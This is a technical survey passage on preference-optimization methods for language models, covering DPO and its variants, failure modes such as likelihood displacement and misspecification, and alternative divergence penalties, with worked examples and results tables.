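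Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) note in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* that a policy is always optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. The identity for $J$ confirms this, because with $\hat r$ as the reward, the soft value is zero and every policy $q$ scores $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$, which is highest at $q = \pi$. But the same is true of the untrained reference model, whose implicit reward is zero everywhere. This optimality is therefore no evidence of good training, which depends on whether the implicit reward predicts what people prefer.

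The equivalence between DPO and RLHF is weaker than the identity for $J$. For every policy, the DPO loss equals the Bradley–Terry loss of the policy's implicit reward, but it is not a rescaled version of $J$. For example, the policy "only B and C" has a $J$ of 0.29 at β = 1, but its DPO loss is infinite if even one labeler prefers A to B. The two methods can share an optimum under several conditions. Labelers' choices must follow the Bradley–Terry model, and there must be enough comparisons to fix each response's reward relative to the others. The policy must be able to represent the target, and RLHF's explicit reward model must be able to represent the same reward.

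The responses in the preference data may also come from a model other than the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues' method samples both responses from the reference model, but developers often reuse public datasets. When the model that wrote the responses isn't available, Rafailov and colleagues suggest first training a reference model on the preferred responses.

### When every comparison goes the same way

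Suppose D appears only in comparisons with B, and B wins all of them. The loss on these comparisons falls toward zero as the gap $\hat r(B)-\hat r(D)$ grows, so no finite gap minimizes it, and the fitted policy gives D a probability of zero at every β. A larger β only reduces the change in probability needed to produce a given gap in implicit reward. In practice, the learning rate and the number of training steps limit the change.

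Unanimity is common when data are sparse. Under the true rewards, labelers prefer B to D 73% of the time, so three labelers would all choose B 39% of the time. A single judgment is always unanimous, and Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* that typical datasets have only one or a few judgments per pair.

Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a remedy that bounds the reward. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) gives their general objective as

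$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\mu}\big[\Psi\big(P(y\text{ preferred to }y')\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where μ is a fixed source of rival responses and Ψ is an increasing function. If Ψ is the log-odds and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, this is the RLHF objective minus a constant. A unanimous preference then has infinite log-odds. Identity preference optimization (IPO) instead uses $\Psi(p)=p$, so a response's reward is its chance of beating a rival. Its loss is the average of

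$$\big(\hat r(y_w)-\hat r(y_l)-\tfrac12\big)^2.$$

To see where the ½ comes from, suppose that B beats D with probability $p$. The loss pushes $\hat r(B)-\hat r(D)$ toward ½ when B wins and toward −½ when D wins, so it is minimized at the weighted average, $p-\tfrac12$. This is also the difference between their win rates against an opponent that is equally likely to be B or D. Even if B always wins, the gap is only ½, so β matters again. The optimum multiplies the odds of D against B by $e^{-1/(2\beta)}$, which is 0.61 at β = 1 and 0.007 at β = 0.1.

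IPO also changes the implied objective from average reward to average win rate. Suppose that labelers chose according to the proxy rewards, with unlimited data. Against responses sampled from the reference model, A would win 38% of the time, B and C 61%, and D 96%. D's lead over B would be only 1.5 times B's lead over A, compared with 3 times under the proxy rewards. With the best β for each method, the true reward would be about 0.70 for IPO's target and 0.60 for the RLHF target. However, a win rate barely reflects how much better a response is. If D really were worth 4, IPO would produce it too rarely.

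Fisch and colleagues fit an explicit reward model first, then train the policy with a squared loss so that the gap in implicit reward between two responses matches the gap in the reward model's scores. If the training pairs cover all responses, the optimum is the RLHF policy for that reward model. The gaps are finite because the reward model's scores are finite. IPO is the special case in which every preferred response scores a fixed amount more than the rejected one.

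A pessimistic version of their method maximizes the improvement over the reference model under the least favorable reward model in a family. For a single reward model, the best attainable improvement is the soft value minus the reference model's average reward, which equals β times the forward KL from the reference model to the target. If the family includes all mixtures of its members, the pessimistic optimum is therefore whichever of the family's targets is closest to the reference model in forward KL. In experiments, both versions performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data. On biased data they did significantly better, especially the pessimistic version.

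### When the preferred response loses probability

The DPO loss contains only the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses become less likely. If training cuts the probability of the preferred response B from 30% to 3% and that of the rejected response D from 1% to 0.001%, the loss on the pair at β = 1 falls from 0.69 to 0.01. Raising B to 90% and leaving D at 1% would only lower the loss to 0.29. Researchers call a drop in the preferred response's probability *likelihood displacement*.

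Fisch and colleagues consider preference data in which no response appears in more than one pair, and a model with a separate parameter for every response. They show that a policy then minimizes the DPO loss if it assigns zero probability to every losing response and nonzero probability to every winning one. Such a policy can put nearly all its probability on responses that no labeler saw.

Training may not find such optima. With a separate parameter for every response, a small gradient step on one comparison always raises the preferred response's probability. In a real network, responses share weights, so the same step can lower it. Suppose a model gives a mild, a firm and an extreme answer with equal probability, and one weight controls how emphatic it is. Raising the weight by one unit adds 0, 1 and 3 to the log-scores of the three answers. Labelers compare only the first two and prefer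 the firm one, so training raises the weight. After an increase of one unit, the firm answer's probability has fallen from 33% to 11%, the mild answer's has fallen to 4%, and the extreme answer's has risen to 84%.

RLHF can also generalize badly from such data, because the reward model must extrapolate to score the extreme answer. But RLHF samples from the policy during training, so the extreme answers would appear in the samples, where the reward model or a person could score them. DPO doesn't sample from the policy during training, so it provides no such chance to catch them.

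### When the policy cannot represent the reward

Even unlimited, noise-free comparisons don't guarantee a good result. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study a policy that cannot represent the target. They prove that DPO picks the implicit reward, among those the policy can express, that minimizes

$$\sum_{y,y'}n(y,y')\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{true}}(y\text{ beats }y')\,\|\,P_{\hat r}(y\text{ beats }y')\big),$$

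where $n(y,y')$ is the number of times that labelers compared the pair. If some policy fits all the preferences exactly, the counts don't matter. Otherwise they determine which preferences the policy gets wrong.

Their example has three responses with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference model, and a policy with one parameter θ that gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making the first response more likely thus makes the second, which is the best, less likely. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO sets βθ close to 1 to match the reward difference between them. Solving the example at β = 1 gives:

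| | First response (reward 2) | Second (reward 3) | Third (reward 1) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first against third | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| RLHF with accurate rewards | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

In the second row, training on correct preferences made the model worse than the reference model. This cannot happen at the optimum of RLHF with accurate rewards, because the reference model is one of the policies RLHF optimizes over. The RLHF objective averages over the policy's own responses, while the DPO loss averages over the pairs in the dataset.

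Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset to each response's implicit reward. It restricts the offsets to directions that would not change the RLHF solution when β is large. In the example, adding 0.5 to the implicit rewards of the first two responses and subtracting 1 from that of the third lets the model fit all the comparisons exactly, with βθ = −0.5. The policy then moves toward the best response regardless of the comparison counts. Gopalan and colleagues report that, on real language models, AuxDPO consistently matched held-out human preferences better than DPO did.

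### When the model of choice is wrong

A different mismatch arises when no reward at all can explain the preferences. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) analyze this in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one response to another are a difference of rewards. Around any three responses, those differences must cancel:

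$$\ell(y_1,y_2)+\ell(y_2,y_3)+\ell(y_3,y_1)=0,$$

where $\ell(y,y')$ is the log-odds that labelers prefer $y$ to $y'$. Wills and colleagues measure the failure by the average square of this sum, which they call the triangle-curl. It is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model holds.

Consistent rankings can violate the condition too. If labelers prefer the first response to the second 73% of the time, and the second to the third 73% of the time, the condition requires that they prefer the first to the third 88% of the time. A rate of 73% would violate it, even though the ranking would still be consistent.

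Cycles are the extreme case. Suppose two thirds of labelers prefer the first response to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three the same implicit reward, so DPO leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. A larger network doesn't help. Wills and colleagues bound the excess loss by the sum of a term for the model's limited capacity, which shrinks as the network grows, and a term for the triangle-curl, which doesn't. Standard RLHF wouldn't help either, because an explicit reward model that gives each response one score has the same limitation.

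They also relate the loss to behavior, which they measure by contextual preference accuracy: how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other one. This accuracy falls short of the best possible by at most $\sqrt2$ times the square root of the excess loss. In the cycle, the shortfall is 0.17 and the bound is 0.34. Likelihood displacement can still occur when accuracy is high, since both responses can lose probability while their ratio improves.

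Developers have proposed many other losses for preference data. *DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choice of loss doesn't determine a theory of human choice. The paper starts from the fact that DPO's penalty, loss and choice model all come from one convex function. A loss is *proper* if its average is smallest when the prediction equals the true probability. The logarithmic loss is proper, and the extra loss from predicting $q$ when the truth is $p$ is the KL divergence from $p$ to $q$, the same kind of divergence DPO uses as its penalty. Convex duality turns the logarithmic loss into the logistic loss that DPO minimizes, and the sigmoid of the Bradley–Terry model is the matching conversion from rewards to probabilities.

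Zhou and colleagues show that a developer can choose one proper loss for the penalty, another for fitting the comparisons, and a separate function to model human choice. Their main result is that any valid pair of reward and loss functions is compatible with any of these choice models. The final loss need not be convex. Different choice models can infer different rewards from the same data. If labelers prefer B to D 73% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of 1, whereas a model with normally distributed noise of unit variance gives 0.62. The data alone don't determine which gap a policy should use, so the choice model is an assumption that a developer has to test on people.

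The framework also allows labelers to abstain, which the Bradley–Terry model rules out because its probabilities for the two choices add up to 1. Abstention is one way to interpret the "margin" $\gamma$ in several later methods, which replace $\sigma(d)$ with $\sigma(d-\gamma)$ for a reward gap $d$. With $\gamma = 1$ and two equally good responses, labelers choose each response 27% of the time and abstain the other 46%. Zhou and colleagues report only a toy experiment, so the practical value of allowing abstention is still unknown.

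### Comparing implicit and explicit reward models

If a DPO-trained policy contains a reward model, we can test it by measuring how often it ranks new pairs of responses correctly. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained implicit and explicit reward models from the same language models, on the same data and with the same loss. The explicit models compute a score from the network's hidden representation of the prompt and response, a vector that reflects much of their meaning, while the implicit models use $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as the score.

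This small difference changes what a training step does to other responses. In an explicit model with fixed representations, a step on one comparison changes another response's reward in proportion to

$$h(\text{other})\cdot\big(h(y_w)-h(y_l)\big),$$

where $h$ is the hidden representation. A paraphrase of the winner has a similar vector, so its reward rises too. An implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the effect of a step also depends on whether the tokens match. When they differ, the effect can reverse: making "Yes" more likely at some position takes probability away from "Sure", even if both would express agreement.

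Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-token responses and fixed representations. On pairs of tokens that never appeared in training, an implicit model's accuracy stays at chance (50%) however long it trains, while an explicit model can rank them correctly if the representations are well organized. In a more realistic test, they trained both kinds of model to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, using four wordings of each. Both kinds were perfect on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

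They then trained six language models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on ordinary preference data. The "changed wording" tests below use paraphrases and translations for the chat-trained models, and a second set of mathematics problems for the others. Entries are average accuracies.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Changed wording | 66.5% | 60.2% |
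| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Changed wording | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The table supports the proposed mechanism, since the implicit models lose most clearly when the surface form changes. A clear exception is that implicit models trained on chat judged mathematics and code better by ten percentage points, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason as an open question.

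They also show that implicit models can learn to recognize good answers without learning to generate them, which counts against the explanation that implicit models do worse because they must learn both. To rank correct answers above wrong ones by a margin δ, a policy only has to raise the probability of correct answers by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, so a correct answer that was very unlikely can remain very unlikely. In an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, implicit models never generated a valid route, yet they recognized valid routes 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for explicit models.

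Zhou and Li (2026) found a similar gap with *RMGAP*, a benchmark of 1,097 tasks. Each task has four responses in different styles, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, and prompts written so that exactly one style fits. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family chose the better response in 62.7% of pairs, compared with 55.4% for the DPO-trained model with the same underlying network. When choosing among all four responses, the reward model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1% (guessing would give 25%). The comparison covers only one pair of models, and language models wrote both the prompts and the responses. It also tests the DPO model as a judge, although its developers trained it to write, and a policy can write well even if it is mediocre at judging other models' text.

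### Dropping the reference model

Some preference methods leave out the reference model to save memory and computation. Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) uses the implicit reward $\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y)$, where $|y|$ is the response's length in tokens, and adds a margin γ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) derives this reward by repeating the DPO calculation with an entropy bonus instead of the KL penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to $e^{r/\alpha}$, so the reward is $\alpha\log\pi$ plus a constant, and the paper sets α to $\beta/|y|$.

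Because this coefficient varies between responses, the derivation isn't quite exact. Setting the derivatives of the length-dependent objective equal gives

$$r(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\big(\log\pi(y)+1\big)+\text{constant}.$$

The additional $\beta/|y|$ cancels only when the two responses have equal length, but it is tiny for long responses. With β = 2 and responses of 100 and 200 tokens, it changes the reward gap by 0.01. The margin doesn't follow from the entropy bonus and has to be added separately.

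SimPO works well on fixed datasets, so Çağatan and Akgün tested whether the corresponding objective also works when the policy generates its own responses. They trained Pythia models to summarize posts, using a learned reward model, and had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' summaries with reference summaries. At a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized with every entropy coefficient they tried. At $10^{-7}$, the better runs won 50–55% of comparisons, up from 30–35% before training. But a run with no entropy bonus won about 50%, so the bonus contributed little.

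The 2.8-billion-parameter model did worse. None of its runs beat the starting model, even at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-8}$, although KL-penalized training gave strong results at $10^{-6}$. Limiting the size of each update much more strictly didn't help. In the failed runs, the entropy bonus, which was meant to regularize the policy, rose during training.

The dual form suggests why. An entropy bonus corresponds to a uniform reference model, so it does not discourage the policy from moving to strange text that the reward model overrates, whereas a KL penalty toward a real reference model does. On a fixed dataset, SimPO's loss compares only responses already written by other models or people, and the margin limits some of the policy's remaining freedom. Çağatan and Akgün measured the reference model's log-probability gap between winners and losers during DPO training and found that its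 batch averages stayed in a fairly narrow range. A constant margin can therefore replace part of what the reference model contributes, but not all of it, since large margins with high learning rates led to extreme falls in likelihood.

### Where implicit rewards do well

None of these failures is inevitable. In Rafailov and colleagues' original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than PPO-based RLHF and matched or improved response quality in summarization and single-turn dialogue.

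More recently, Yamashita and colleagues used the implicit reward for online training, in which the policy keeps generating new responses for comparison. Their method, POLPO, is for tasks with several automatic checks, such as the tests a program must pass. One program counts as better than another only if it passes every test the other passes and at least one more. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. Then A is better than C, but B is not comparable with either. POLPO treats implicit rewards as scores in a ranking model and maximizes the total probability of all rankings that agree with the known comparisons. With a single comparison, this is equivalent to minimizing the DPO loss.

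These comparisons are always unanimous because a program that passes a test passes it every time, so maximizing the likelihood puts no finite limit on the reward gap. This is less dangerous than with human labels because the test results have no sampling noise, and sampling new responses reveals any probability that has moved to untested programs.

In all 15 runs of a small program-writing task with 60 tests, POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program after sampling about 100,000 programs. GRPO rewarded for passing all 60 tests never reached 90% within 512,000 samples. GRPO rewarded for the fraction of tests passed reached it in 7 of 15 runs. In one setting, this version passed 98% of tests on average but had only a 0.03% chance of passing one particular test. On MBPP and APPS, two sets of programming problems, POLPO also produced more fully correct programs than either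 version of GRPO.

The implicit reward explains only part of POLPO's gain. When Yamashita and colleagues kept POLPO's likelihood but used only whether each program was fully correct, it failed on the small task, as GRPO had. Most of the gain on that task came from comparing partly correct programs without having to rank every pair.

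## Choosing a different divergence

At β = 0.5, the RLHF target gives D 88% of the probability because the KL penalty converts rewards into probabilities through an exponential. Other convex penalties convert them differently, so a developer can adjust how strongly training favors a rare, high-scoring response without changing the reward model.

### From penalty to probability

Most of the alternatives are *f-divergences*. For a convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$,

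$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,f\!\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right).$$

At the best policy, $r(y)-\beta f'(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ must equal the same constant λ for every response with positive probability, as in the KL case. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\right),$$

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) states this formula for penalties whose derivative $f'$ is invertible and undefined at zero. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) covers the remaining case, in which $f'$ has a finite limit at zero. A response whose reward is too low then gets a probability of exactly zero.

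The α-divergences form a family with $f'(t)=(t^{\alpha-1}-1)/(\alpha-1)$. Their optimum is

$$\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big[1+(\alpha-1)\frac{r(y)-\lambda}{\beta}\Big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)},$$

where $[x]_+$ is $x$ if positive and 0 otherwise. Brekelmans and colleagues call this function of the reward an α-exponential. It becomes the ordinary exponential as α approaches 1.

| Penalty | Optimum | Treatment of extreme rewards |
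|---|---|---|
| (β/2) × chi-squared (α = 2) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,[1+(r-\lambda)/\beta]_+$ | Probability rises linearly with reward; low rewards can cut it to zero |
| α between 1 and 2 | The formula above | Probability rises as a power of reward; zeros are possible |
| β × reverse KL (α = 1) | $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{(r-\lambda)/\beta}$ | Probability rises exponentially; no zeros |
| α between 0 and 1 | The formula above | The multiplier grows without bound at a finite reward; no zeros |
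| β × forward KL (α = 0) | $\beta\,\pi_{\text{ref}}/(\Lambda-r)$, with Λ = λ + β | The multiplier grows without bound as $r$ approaches Λ; low rewards reduce probability slowly |

The chi-squared divergence here is $\sum_y(\pi(y)-\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))^2/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$. Papers differ on whether to include a factor of ½, and some number the α-divergences in the opposite direction.

Let $R$ be the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Under the chi-squared penalty, no response's probability can grow by a factor of more than $1+R/\beta$, and under the forward KL penalty, none can shrink by more than that factor. In the four-response example with $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is 9, whereas reverse KL allows changes in either direction by a factor of up to $e^8\approx2{,}981$.

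With any of these penalties, two responses with equal rewards keep the ratio of probabilities they had under the reference model, because the multiplier depends only on the reward. So if a checker marks answers right or wrong, all the penalties have the same optimum once β is set for each to give the same pass rate. The chi-squared optimum is exactly the filtered model whenever β is no larger than the reference model's pass rate.

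### The four responses under three penalties

With the chi-squared penalty at β = 1, every response keeps a positive probability, and λ is the reference model's average reward, 0.53. D's probability is then $0.01\times(1+4-0.53)\approx4.5\%$. At β = 0.5, A's probability falls to zero and λ rises to 0.56. The forward KL penalty requires solving numerically for Λ, which is about 4.014 at β = 1.

| | Chi-squared, β = 1 | Reverse KL, β = 1 | Forward KL, β = 1 | Chi-squared, β = 0.5 | Reverse KL, β = 0.5 | Forward KL, β = 0.5 |
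|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of A | 23.5% | 21.0% | 12.5% | 0% | 1.5% | 6.2% |
| Probability of B | 44.1% | 34.3% | 10.0% | 56.4% | 6.5% | 5.0% |
| Probability of C | 27.9% | 21.7% | 6.3% | 35.7% | 4.1% | 3.2% |
| Probability of D | 4.5% | 23.0% | 71.3% | 7.9% | 87.9% | 85.6% |
| Average proxy reward | 0.90 | 1.48 | 3.01 | 1.24 | 3.62 | 3.51 |
| Average true reward | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

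These columns don't compare like with like, because equal β doesn't mean equal strength. The three penalties agree only when β is large: at β = 20, each gives D about 1.2%. At smaller values, the same β lets the forward KL policy move much further than the chi-squared one. A fairer comparison chooses β separately for each penalty so that the average proxy reward is the same:

| Average proxy reward | True reward, chi-squared | True reward, reverse KL | True reward, forward KL |
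|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.78 (β = 0.79) | 0.60 (β = 1.42) | 0.49 (β = 3.26) |
| 1.48 | 0.84 (β = 0.21) | 0.56 (β = 1.00) | 0.41 (β = 2.62) |
| 3.00 | 0.33 (β = 0.045) | 0.26 (β = 0.62) | 0.16 (β = 1.01) |

Chi-squared still does best, because it gets more of its proxy reward from B and C and less from D. This ranking depends on where the reward model is wrong. If D really were worth 4 and B and C were worthless, the true rewards in the first row would be 0.22, 0.40 and 0.51, and forward KL would do best. Chi-squared is the better choice when a developer distrusts high scores for rare responses more than scores for common ones. It is still unsafe when β is below 0.03, because its target then always answers D.

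The attitude to risk changes too. If no response is cut off, the best value of the chi-squared objective is exactly

$$\text{mean}+\frac{\text{variance}}{2\beta},$$

the first two terms of the series for the KL soft value. The objective is still risk-seeking toward the spread of rewards in the reference model, but skewness and heavy tails no longer add to its value. If the proxy reward has a finite variance, a limit on the chi-squared divergence also limits the average proxy reward, even when the tails are too heavy for a KL limit to do so.

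### Why chi-squared works as pessimism

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that chi-squared measures how far a reward model's accuracy carries over from the reference model to another policy. Suppose the reward model's average squared error is $\varepsilon^2$ on responses from the reference model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average error on responses from π is at most

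$$\varepsilon\sqrt{C^\pi},\qquad C^\pi=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}=1+\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

This is at most $\frac{\beta}{2}C^\pi+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}$. Subtracting the chi-squared penalty from the estimated reward therefore gives a lower bound on the true reward, up to a constant that is the same for every policy. Reinforcement learning researchers call maximizing a lower bound *pessimism*.

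In the example, ε is 0.4. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is 1 for the reference model, 2.04 for "only B and C" and 100 for "always D". For "always D", the bound on the error is $0.4\times10=4$, which equals D's error. The KL divergence of this policy is only 4.61, because KL grows with the logarithm of the probability ratio.

A related result assumes less about the size of the error. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) supposes only that proxy and true rewards have some positive correlation ρ under the reference policy. The proxy, measured in standard deviations from its mean, is then ρ times the true reward, measured the same way, plus an uncorrelated remainder. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the remainder gives

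$$\frac{\text{true gain}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\left[\frac{\text{proxy gain}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})}\right].$$

The correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward in the four-response example is 0.76, even though the proxy misjudges D. For the chi-squared target at β = 1, the inequality guarantees a true reward of at least 0.63, and the actual value is 0.72. For the reverse KL target at β = 0.5, it guarantees only 0.09, and the actual value is 0.11. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching penalty strength as $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 0.40 here. A developer would have to estimate ρ from accurately scored responses, and if D never appeared in that sample, the proxy would look perfect.

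*Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to how often an agent visits each state and action. In several benchmark environments with exploitable rewards, the chi-squared penalty often gave a higher true reward than the KL penalty and was less sensitive to its coefficient.

### Chi-squared preference optimization

Changing the penalty also changes DPO. Rearranging the optimum gives $r(y)=\beta f'(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))+\lambda$, and λ cancels when we compare two responses to the same prompt. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) used this relation to replace the logarithm in DPO with $f'$ in an attempt to preserve more diversity.

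Pure chi-squared breaks the relation, since a probability of zero doesn't reveal how low the reward is. At β = 0.5, the target in the example gives A no probability, and would do the same if A's reward were −10. Huang and colleagues therefore add a KL penalty with the same β, which keeps all probabilities positive. The derivative of the combined penalty is $\phi(t)=t+\log t$, and the loss of their method, χPO, is the average of

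$$-\log\sigma\Big(\text{clip}\big[\beta\,\phi(t_w)-\beta\,\phi(t_l)\big]\Big),\qquad t=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the ratios for the winner and the loser. Clipping keeps the difference between $-2R_{\max}$ and $2R_{\max}$ if rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Apart from clipping, the only change from DPO is the extra $t$.

That term dominates when a response has become much more likely than under the reference model. For large rewards, the response's probability therefore grows roughly in proportion to the reward under χPO, rather than exponentially as under DPO. With unlimited data from labelers who chose according to the proxy rewards, χPO would give D a probability of 3.2% at β = 1 and 6.0% at β = 0.5, while DPO would give it 23% and 88%.

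The main theorem compares χPO's policy with any other policy $\pi^\star$. With a suitable β and high probability, the shortfall in true reward is at most of order

$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\pi^\star}\log|\Pi|}{n}},$$

where $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies under consideration and $V_{\max}$ limits the differences between implicit rewards. The data need to cover only the policy that the developer hopes to match. Matching "only B and C" to a given accuracy takes about a fiftieth of the data needed to match "always D". Guarantees for DPO depend instead on the worst-covered policy in the class. Huang and colleagues construct a case where DPO's shortfall decreases only as $1/\log n$, whatever the β, while χPO's decreases as $1/\sqrt n$. Halving a shortfall of $1/\log n$ requires squaring the number of comparisons.

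The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, that both responses in each pair come from the reference model, and that the policy class contains the optimum of the combined penalty. The best β depends on the unknown coverage of $\pi^\star$, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to choose it from data. The required number of comparisons also grows with the square of the constant $e^{2R_{\max}}$. With rewards between 0 and 4, the constant is about 3,000, which multiplies the number of comparisons by about 9 million. Developers can therefore use the theorem to judge which method copes better with poor coverage, but not to decide how much data to collect.

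Their experiments on summarizing Reddit posts are preliminary. The entries are win rates over three seeds, with standard errors:

| Passes over the data | χPO, β = 0.05 | DPO, β = 0.05 | χPO, β = 0.005 | DPO, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 56.5 ± 1.3% | 55.8 ± 2.1% | 50.6 ± 1.6% | 14.7 ± 3.9% |
| Two | 56.1 ± 0.6% | 50.3 ± 0.8% | 52.8 ± 2.3% | 3.4 ± 1.5% |
| Four | 48.0 ± 1.6% | 38.0 ± 0.7% | 51.6 ± 0.8% | 0.5 ± 0.2% |

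At the usual setting for DPO, β = 0.05 and one pass, the two methods are indistinguishable. χPO's performance suffers less when β is poorly chosen or training runs too long. Part of this advantage arises because χPO adds a second penalty to the one DPO applies at the same β. It would be fairer to compare the χPO runs at β = 0.005 with a DPO run at a larger β.

### What a forward KL penalty covers

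Researchers often choose forward KL because it is "mass-covering": a policy that minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$ for a fixed target $p$ has to cover everything that $p$ produces. But a forward KL penalty added to a reward defines a different problem:

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi).$$

The fixed distribution inside the divergence is now the reference model. The penalty makes the policy keep some probability on every answer the reference model produces, including the bad ones, and the reward determines where the rest of the probability goes. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives B a probability of 1.0%, compared with three in a trillion under reverse KL, but a user would still see D 97% of the time.

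GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient of this objective isn't, in general, the gradient of a forward KL divergence to any fixed target. The Bregman formula shows what replaces it. If $G$ is the optimum, a policy π that gives every response positive probability falls short of it by

$$\beta\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\Big[\frac{\pi(y)}{G(y)}-1-\log\frac{\pi(y)}{G(y)}\Big].$$

The logarithm penalizes giving a response too little probability, as forward KL would, but the weights come from the reference model instead of the target. In GX-Chen and colleagues' simulation with two equally good regions, training with either KL penalty put more probability on the region that was already more likely under the reference model.

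Forward KL also gives no direct protection against responses that the reference model never produces, because they don't appear in the penalty. If we add a fifth response to the example, with a reference probability of zero and a mistaken proxy reward of 5, the optimum under forward KL at β = 1 produces it 77% of the time, whereas reverse KL and chi-squared rule it out. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the optimality gap of forward-KL-regularized RLHF shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ with $n$ samples. This result is about how fast the method learns and doesn't imply that the optimum is diverse.

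### Better diversity from mass-covering penalties

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) nevertheless report that forward KL preserves diversity well. Their method, DPH-RL, samples several answers to each prompt from the original model. Training then uses only a divergence from the original model on prompts which that model usually gets right, and only the reward on the rest.

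With forward KL, the first part amounts to supervised training on the original model's own correct answers. This training minimizes the forward KL from the filtered model to the policy. The target is fixed, so the usual intuition about coverage applies. GX-Chen and colleagues' result is compatible with this finding because it concerns a reward and a penalty on the same prompt, and this method avoids combining them that way.

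Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to write database queries on the Bird dataset. They then tested it on Bird, on another query dataset called Spider, and on mathematics, which the training didn't include. In the last three columns, a problem counts as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. "JS" is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint.

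| | Bird, one attempt | Bird, 16 attempts | Spider, 16 attempts | Mathematics, several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4% | 75.0% | 93.2% | 60.4% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 52.4% |
| Reverse KL | 60.0% | 71.8% | 80.6% | 48.5% |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4% | 71.6% | 85.7% | 61.0% |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8% | 72.4% | 84.1% | 60.2% |

Forward and reverse KL perform about equally on Bird but differ greatly on other tasks, so the clearest benefit is that the model forgets less of what it could already do. The split between prompts also matters. When Li and colleagues used both the reward and the JS loss on all prompts, success within 16 attempts rose to 76.6% on Bird and 90.3% on Spider, but single-attempt accuracy on Bird fell to 57.4%, below GRPO's.

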